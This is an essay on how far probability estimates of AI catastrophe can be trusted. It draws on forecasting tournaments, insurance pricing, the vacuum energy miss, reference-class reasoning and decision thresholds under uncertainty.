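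In their replies to critics, Cappelen and colleagues accept that their method gives an upper bound, but doubt that the bound is far too high. They compare the method to guessing whether a friend will come to a party by listing the usual reasons for staying away. This makes the method look better than it is, because we know those reasons from having been to many parties and have no similar experience of AI catastrophes. A list also gives a real bound only if the probabilities on it are right, and the ones they use are guesses.

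### How wrong a probability can be

If someone estimates the risk at 10%, the estimate can be too low by at most a factor of ten, because no probability can exceed 100%. It can be too high by any factor, because the true risk might be one in a million or one in a trillion. (For an event that can happen only once, the "true" risk means the figure that somebody with much better information would give.) In general, an estimate of p can be too low by at most log10(1/p) orders of magnitude, which is six for an estimate of one in a million.

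An estimate of 10% could therefore be 120 orders of magnitude too high, like the vacuum energy calculation, but it could never be 120 orders too low. A limit on the size of an error doesn't determine how likely the error is, so this difference is not a strong reason to expect calculated risks of catastrophe to be exaggerated.

The asymmetry also depends on which event the estimate describes. A 10% risk of catastrophe is a 90% chance of survival, and an estimate of 90% can be too high by any factor but too low by a factor of at most about 1.1. In the layered model, the pessimist's probability of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, a gap of 3.8 orders of magnitude, but their probabilities of survival, 34% and 99.99%, differ by a factor of only about three.

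For a decision, the difference between two probabilities usually matters more than their ratio. If the estimate is 10% and the true risk is one in a trillion, people have prepared for about 10 percentage points of risk that didn't exist. If the true risk is 100%, they have failed to prepare for 90 points. The second error could do far more harm, even though the estimate is off by a factor of only 10, compared with 100 billion in the first case.

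### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) don't object to people making such estimates, but they don't want governments to rely on them. A government that restricts what people can do has to explain why, and they argue that nobody can justify any particular probability.

Most estimates of risk come from past cases. An insurer can look at accidents involving similar drivers in the same city, and its estimate might change by 20% if it chose a different set of drivers. There is no comparable set of past cases for human extinction caused by AI. People have tried using animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but none of these shows how likely people are to lose control of a superintelligent machine.

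A good theory can make up for a lack of recorded cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact large enough to threaten humanity, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones and know how much rarer impacts become as size increases. Physicists can calculate how much energy it would take to fill the sky with dust and ruin harvests everywhere. AI has no comparable theory. The closest thing is the brain-based estimate of how much computing AI would need, and Narayanan and Kapoor point out that it doesn't address loss of control.

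The remaining estimates rest on judgement, and people's judgements differ. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of late 2022, participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The AI experts' median estimate for extinction by AI before 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. The median among superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, was 0.38%.

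Track records may not be enough to tell who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the exact probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. If those probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, showing which forecaster is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that overestimating rare risks is undetectable in practice.

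That goes too far, because how soon a test catches the bias depends on its mix of questions. If a forecaster gives each of 300 unrelated disasters a 1% chance and none of them happens, that outcome had only a 5% chance under the forecaster's own figures. Tests made up entirely of rare events would therefore catch the bias much sooner. The argument is still right that they wouldn't show whether someone good at forecasting floods and coups is also good at forecasting an AI catastrophe.

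The usual reply is that decisions imply probabilities even when nobody has written them down. Suppose a safety measure costs $10 billion and would halve the risk of a $10 trillion loss. The measure is worth its cost if the risk is above 0.2%, so a government that rejects it as too expensive is acting as if the risk were lower than that. If the measure cost $1 trillion, the break-even risk would be 20%.

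This reply shows how accurate an estimate needs to be, though it doesn't give anybody's estimate more authority. The superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3% are both high enough to justify the cheap measure but too low to justify the expensive one. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly recommend policies that help across a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

The essay is less cautious when it says that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. A reader's comment objects that nobody can be confident of this if the risk can't be estimated, and that policies should also work if the risk is high. The essay places the burden of proof on those who want to restrict people's freedom, which is a reasonable political principle but not evidence about the size of the risk.

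Another comment argues that a government can't judge a measure from a single probability of catastrophe, however well estimated, because it needs to know how much the measure would change the risk. An asteroid has some chance of hitting the Earth if nobody does anything, and one can compare every plan with that chance. AI has no such natural baseline, because companies already try to make their products controllable.

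### Pricing catastrophes like an insurer

Insurers already estimate losses from disasters that have never happened. Under the US terrorism insurance programme, for example, the government has asked them to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. The scenario specifies the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction.

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose that one team write detailed stories of AI catastrophes and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each. An agency would combine and publish the results, and then the process would start again with a new story. They think the main obstacle is that nobody has thought of many of the possible harms, so nobody can estimate how likely those are. Repeating the process would gradually reduce the number of these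 unforeseen harms.

The calculation starts from a simple insurance model in which catastrophes happen at random and each has a cost. The expected loss per year is the average number of catastrophes per year multiplied by their average cost. To use invented figures, if a certain kind of AI disaster happened once in 200 years on average and cost $500 billion, the expected loss would be $2.5 billion a year. If it happened once in 20,000 years, the expected loss would be $25 million a year.

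Asking people for a detailed story of a disaster is a better way to find out what they have overlooked than asking them for one number. The story gives critics something to attack, and it can show where a precaution would have stopped the disaster. Keeping the writers apart from the underwriters may also help, since people who invent a vivid disaster are likely to find it convincing.

Asking underwriters about AI disasters doesn't supply the missing reference class. The Atlanta exercise mainly asked insurers to estimate losses, which they can do from property values and medical costs. Carpenter and colleagues would also ask underwriters how likely each AI disaster is, with no history of claims to work from. Insurers can put a price on a ruined city, but not on human extinction, because nobody would be left to make a claim. A very detailed story is also less likely to come true than a vaguer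 version of it, so a low probability for one story is weak evidence about the total risk.

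## How much one vast miss should lower trust in another estimate

Underwriters who price an AI catastrophe have no history of claims to check their figures against. It is tempting to borrow a track record from another field, and the vacuum energy calculation has the most dramatic one. The argument goes like this:

1. Quantum field theory is extremely well tested, yet it gave a number that was wrong by a vast factor.
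2. Estimates about AI rest on much weaker theory.
3. If a strong theory can be that wrong, a weaker one can be at least as wrong.
4. So estimates about AI deserve less trust.

Trusting one estimate less because another missed is an argument by analogy. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the general form: two things are alike in some known ways and the first has a further feature, so the second plausibly has it too. Arguments of this form can be absurd. "Has the same colour as" and "has the same length as" have the same logical properties, but we have no reason to expect lines of one length to gather in groups because swans of one colour do.

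The philosopher Mary Hesse required an argument from analogy to have a causal link between the known similarities and the inferred one. She also ruled out analogies where the two cases are known to differ in something essential. Applying her conditions to the vacuum energy miss means finding out what caused it and whether the same cause affects an AI estimate.

### Testing the steps

The first premise needs the extra assumption that the bare constant doesn't cancel the vacuum contribution.

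The second is mostly true. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), there is no standard method for calculating the probability of an AI catastrophe. But some AI quantities, such as the growth of training compute, are measured and need little theory.

The third premise is the weakest. The electron's magnetism and the vacuum energy show that how well a theory has been tested is a poor guide to the accuracy of any particular number calculated from it. Weinberg had no theory of where vacuum energy comes from, yet his limit was only about two orders of magnitude above the observed value.

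The conclusion could mean that AI estimates deserve less trust than the electron prediction. That is true, but it follows from the second premise alone. The conclusion could also mean that people should trust AI estimates less after hearing about the vacuum energy than they did before. That is true only if they learn something new from the vacuum case. Someone who has already discounted a forecast because its theory is weak shouldn't discount it again for the same reason.

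### What the cases share

Both kinds of estimate can extend a theory or trend far beyond the range where anyone has tested it. A cutoff at the Planck energy is some 15 orders of magnitude above the energy of the LHC's collisions, which reach about 10^4 GeV. Cotra's 2020 medium-horizon figure was 11.5 orders of magnitude above the largest training run at the time.

An arbitrary choice can also dominate the answer. Lowering the cutoff from the Planck energy to 1,000 GeV removes about half of the 120 orders of magnitude in the vacuum energy miss. Cotra's training horizon could be anything from one second to 10^9 seconds, so this one poorly known input can change the result by nine orders of magnitude.

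Modest errors in an estimate's inputs grow when the calculation raises those inputs to powers or multiplies them together. The vacuum energy depends on the fourth power of the cutoff, and Cotra's training compute depends on the 1.8th power of the model's speed. Anyone can look for these features in an AI estimate and calculate roughly how much they matter, without mentioning physics.

### What they don't share

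Unlike the vacuum energy calculation, an AI forecast has no free constant that could cancel a wrong answer, so a failed forecast would simply be wrong. Energy density also scales as the fourth power of energy, so a difference of 15 orders of magnitude in energy becomes 60 in energy density. Cotra's 11.5 orders of magnitude are already measured in training compute, so they don't grow in this way. A probability also can't exceed 100%, whereas energy density has no obvious upper limit.

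The biggest difference is that people can correct some AI estimates as they go. Koberinski and colleagues describe how astronomers calculated the planets' orbits from Newton's theory, looked for small discrepancies and searched for their causes. A discrepancy in the orbit of Uranus led astronomers to Neptune. Each correction allowed a more precise calculation, which exposed smaller discrepancies. Dark energy offers few chances to make such corrections because nobody can isolate it or experiment on it, and its effects appear only over enormous distances.

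Forecasts of computing are more like the case of the planets. Data exposed the error in Cotra's growth rate within five years. If algorithms have become three times as efficient each year, a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2026 is less than six orders of magnitude below Cotra's medium-horizon figure, about half the gap in 2020.

A probability of catastrophe is much harder to correct, because the next decade will probably pass safely whether the risk is 1% or 10%.

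*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons, and finds that an analogy can be a useful warning even when the two cases aren't very similar. Copying a policy from one to the other requires a much closer match. Similarly, the vacuum energy miss is a good reason to check an AI estimate for arbitrary inputs and for inputs raised to high powers, but not to add 120 orders of magnitude to its error bars.

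### The worst case is a biased sample

People remember the vacuum energy calculation because it may be the worst prediction in physics. Philosophers have similarly argued over whether famous failures should lower trust in other theories. In 1981 Larry Laudan listed a dozen once-successful theories that scientists now reject, including the theory that heat is a fluid. Some philosophers conclude from such lists that today's successful theories are probably false too.

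Mizrahi, in *Historical Inductions*, objects that these lists are not random samples of theories. A few vivid failures don't show how often theories fail, just as a few smokers who never get cancer don't show that smoking is safe. Mizrahi thinks a random sample might even support optimism.

A calculation shows how much the selection matters. Suppose theorists have made 1,000 independent estimates, and the failure rate is equally likely to be 1% or 50%. You pick one estimate at random, and it is a failure. A failure is 50 times as likely at the 50% rate as at the 1% rate, so the probability of the higher rate rises from 50% to 98%.

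Now suppose somebody searches all 1,000 and tells you about the worst. Even if the failure rate is only 1%, the chance that at least one has failed is 99.996%. You therefore learn almost nothing about the rate from hearing of a failure, and the probability of the higher rate stays at about 50%.

The vacuum energy miss shows that a calculation from a good theory can be wrong by an enormous factor. Anyone who thought this was impossible should change their mind, but one miss is very little evidence of how often such errors happen.

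### How far one more failure moves the rate

Ignore the selection problem for a moment and treat the vacuum energy as an ordinary new case. If a person's starting belief is worth n earlier cases, f of them failures, one more failure changes the estimated failure rate from f/n to

(f + 1)/(n + 1)

This is the standard Bayesian result when the starting belief is a beta distribution. The first two rows of the table both start from a rate of 20%, but with different amounts of evidence behind it. The other rows use different classes of estimate.

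| Starting belief or class | Cases | Failures | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak belief | 5 | 1 | 20% | 33% |
| Strong belief | 100 | 20 | 20% | 20.8% |
| Predictions of particle physics (invented numbers) | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Four well-known physics estimates | 4 | 2 | 50% | 60% |
| Estimates about AI | any | any | any | no change |

The four well-known estimates are Kelvin's age of the Earth, Frisch and Peierls's critical mass, Gaillard and Lee's charm quark mass and Schwinger's value for the electron's magnetism. If a miss of more than one order of magnitude counts as a failure, the first two failed. The failure rate is so high partly because the four cases were chosen for being interesting, which makes them a very poor sample.

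The last row doesn't change because the vacuum energy estimate isn't about AI. Someone who wants it to count has to group it with AI estimates in a larger class, such as "numbers calculated from theory", and the data can't show whether that class is the right one.

*Global and Local Pessimistic Meta-Inductions* argues that inferring future failures from past ones works better within one field, such as medicine, than across all of science. For AI, this means looking at earlier AI forecasts. Moravec's first date of 2010 was too early, while Cotra's date of about 2050 now looks too late. These misses are a good reason to expect large errors, but they give little reason to move the next forecast earlier or later, because they seem to be in opposite directions.

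### Inside and outside views

A forecast can take the inside view, which works from the details of the case, or the outside view, which looks at how similar cases turned out. EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view*, which cites a 1993 paper on the subject by Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, gives the example of a team that wants to know how long it will take to design a school curriculum. The team can study its own plan and members, or it can find out how long other teams took.

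The outside view works well when there are many similar cases. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo complains that people now use the term for almost anything, even a gut feeling that a claim sounds too weird, and give these uses the authority the term earned from real statistics. He describes an analogy as a reference class with lower standards, since it can have very few cases and weaker similarities. Comparing AI forecasts with the vacuum energy is an analogy in this sense.

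Even when real cases exist, somebody has to choose which ones to count. In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander calls trading competing examples "reference class tennis". In his illustration, perhaps a hundred major inventions have appeared since agriculture and none has killed everyone, which suggests the risk from AI is near 0%. But species have also given rise to more intelligent ones about a dozen times, and Alexander says the newer species wiped out the older one each time, which suggests a risk near 100%. This second class is dubious, because a species that gradually evolves into another hasn't been killed by it.

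In an interview quoted in Conversable Economist's *Reference class forecasting* (2023), Kahneman advised trying several reference classes. If they agree, the answer is probably about right, and if they don't, more thought is needed. Classes that give 0% and 100% disagree, so this is a case that needs more thought.

Magnus and Callender (2004), in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, suggest a way out of a similar deadlock. They distinguish "wholesale" arguments, about whether successful theories in general are true, from "retail" ones about a particular claim. A wholesale argument depends on the share of all candidate theories that are true, which nobody knows. But we can decide whether atoms exist by looking at the experiments on atoms. For AI estimates, the retail approach means examining the inputs and the formula, which is how critics could have found the weak growth rate in Cotra's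 forecast in 2020.

### Confidence inside and outside an argument

A retail argument can still contain an unnoticed mistake. Alexander (2010), in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, distinguishes the probability a model gives from the confidence a person should have after allowing for the model being wrong. Ord and colleagues' formula expresses the same idea, and Alexander's examples help show where the estimate should move.

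Suppose a model gives the incumbent in an election a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning, and you know nothing else about the race. Without the model you would say 50%, so any doubt about the model moves you back towards 50%. By contrast, if a billion people each have one lottery ticket, Bob's chance of winning is one in a billion, and doubts about whether the lottery is fair hardly change that, because you have no more reason to think it is rigged for Bob than for anyone else.

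Before the 2016 US presidential election, Princeton Election Consortium's *All estimates point toward HRC>50% probability* gave Hillary Clinton a 98% to 99% chance of winning, or about 95% under a more conservative assumption. FiveThirtyEight, another forecasting site, gave her 60% to 70%. She lost, an outcome 15 to 40 times as likely under FiveThirtyEight's forecast as under the Consortium's main one. One election can't settle which model was better, but this result is fairly strong evidence that the Consortium was too confident.

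Not all high confidence should be treated this way. *Advancing Certainty* discusses the common challenge to imagine making a million equally confident statements and being wrong only once. At one every ten seconds, this would take months, and anybody would slip up from exhaustion, but those slips wouldn't weaken the evidence for any one statement. This argument seems right for simple claims with a lot of evidence, but it does little to defend a long calculation about AI, where the mistake is more likely to be in an assumption.

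Agreement between forecasters isn't a good measure of outside confidence either. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) gave 241 language models a question from a survey of AI researchers. The researchers' answers had ranged from 0% to 100%, while the middle 90% of the models' answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, with a median of 10%. But language models learn from much of the same text, so they may share the same errors. When the models reasoned more, their estimates barely changed and their stated uncertainty grew, mostly towards higher risk.

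### Uncertainty doesn't point in one direction

If doubt moves people back to their earlier beliefs, it matters what those beliefs were. The economist Tyler Cowen argues that nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press or fossil fuels, and that nobody can foresee those of AI. He calls existential risk from AI a "distant possibility", like every other future we might imagine, and favours going ahead with AI.

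Alexander calls it the "safe uncertainty fallacy" to argue that because nobody knows what will happen, everything will be fine. He imagines astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth. Nobody would know what it was going to do, but that would not be reassuring. It would also be a mistake to list a hundred things the aliens might want and conclude that the chance of their killing everyone is 1%, because the possibilities aren't equally likely and adding more harmless ones to the list would lower the figure.

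Cowen's better argument is that destruction is easier to describe than a future in which everything holds together, so people who argue about AI for long enough may talk themselves into pessimism. This gives a reason to expect errors in one direction, but it doesn't show how large they are, and splitting a catastrophe into many steps can push estimates the other way.

The opposite mistake is to treat ignorance as evidence of disaster. Alexander comes close to this when he says that a person who knows nothing about a statement should give it a 50% chance. That rule would assign a total of 150% to three statements, only one of which can be true: AI will cause human extinction, AI will permanently take power but leave people alive, and AI will do neither. The rule's results depend on how one divides up the possibilities, which is what Alexander objected to in the list of aliens' motives. He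 based his own 33% estimate of extinction from AI on having thought about the question a lot, not on the rule.

Cotra's forecast shows why the direction of an error matters. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes critics who noticed that the model could be wrong and concluded that they needn't worry about AI arriving soon. The model was wrong about growth, but correcting that error brings the predicted date closer.

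Past false alarms are also hard to interpret, because they can raise both the chance that AI is never dangerous and the chance that it becomes dangerous at the next threshold. A comment on Astral Codex Ten quotes an argument that people worried about models trained with 10^23 operations, and then about 10^24, and both turned out to be safe. Suppose there is a 50% chance that no amount of compute is dangerous, and a 5% chance for each of ten levels, from 10^23 to 10^32, that danger starts there. After the first two levels prove safe, the chance that AI is never dangerous rises to 56%, and the chance that danger starts at the next level, 10^25, rises from 5% to 5.6%.

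### When uncertainty should change a decision

Suppose the best estimate is that a dangerous ability takes 10^28 operations to train. The table shows the chance that a training run is large enough to produce it, assuming the error in the estimate follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

| Size of the run | Chance if the typical error is 0.3 orders | Chance if the typical error is 2 orders |
|---|---|---|
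| 10^27 | 0.04% | 31% |
| 10^28 | 50% | 50% |
| 10^29 | 99.96% | 69% |

Although the best estimate stays the same, more uncertainty makes the smallest run much more likely to be dangerous and the largest run less likely to be.

Suppose a safety test costs $1 million and would prevent a $1 billion loss if the model is dangerous. The test is worth its cost if the chance of danger is above 0.1%. For the run of 10^27 operations, the developer should skip the test if the estimate is precise and do it if the estimate is uncertain. For the two larger runs, the test is worth doing either way, so a better estimate wouldn't change the decision.

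If the precaution costs $800 million, the chance has to be above 80% to justify it. The developer should then take the precaution for the largest run if the estimate is precise, but not if the estimate is uncertain. Wide uncertainty is therefore a good argument for cheap precautions against unlikely disasters, but it can be an argument against very expensive precautions.

The stakes matter as much as the odds. Ord and colleagues note that an extra one in a million chance of a house fire doesn't deserve attention, but the same extra chance of a billion deaths does. That adds 1,000 expected deaths.

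Regulators sometimes deal with uncertainty by using one end of a range. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains that a cautious regulator can use the upper end of the estimated probability of harm, and one who wants to avoid unnecessary rules can use the lower end. Either choice can be reasonable, but it reflects which mistake the regulator would rather make and doesn't make the estimate more accurate. Using the same end at every step can also push the final estimate too far in that direction. In the earlier invented example with four factors, multiplying the best guesses gives 10 deaths a year, and multiplying the upper ends gives 100,000.

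An unreliable estimate can also help people decide where to look more closely. Magnus and Callender imagine a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test that detects every case but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. Out of 1,000 people, about 51 test positive, and only one of them, or 2%, is ill. It would be wrong to tell all 51 that they are ill, but quarantining them would contain the disease and inconvenience only 50 healthy people, while quarantining everyone would inconvenience 999. Doctors with a better, more expensive test would need it for only those 51.
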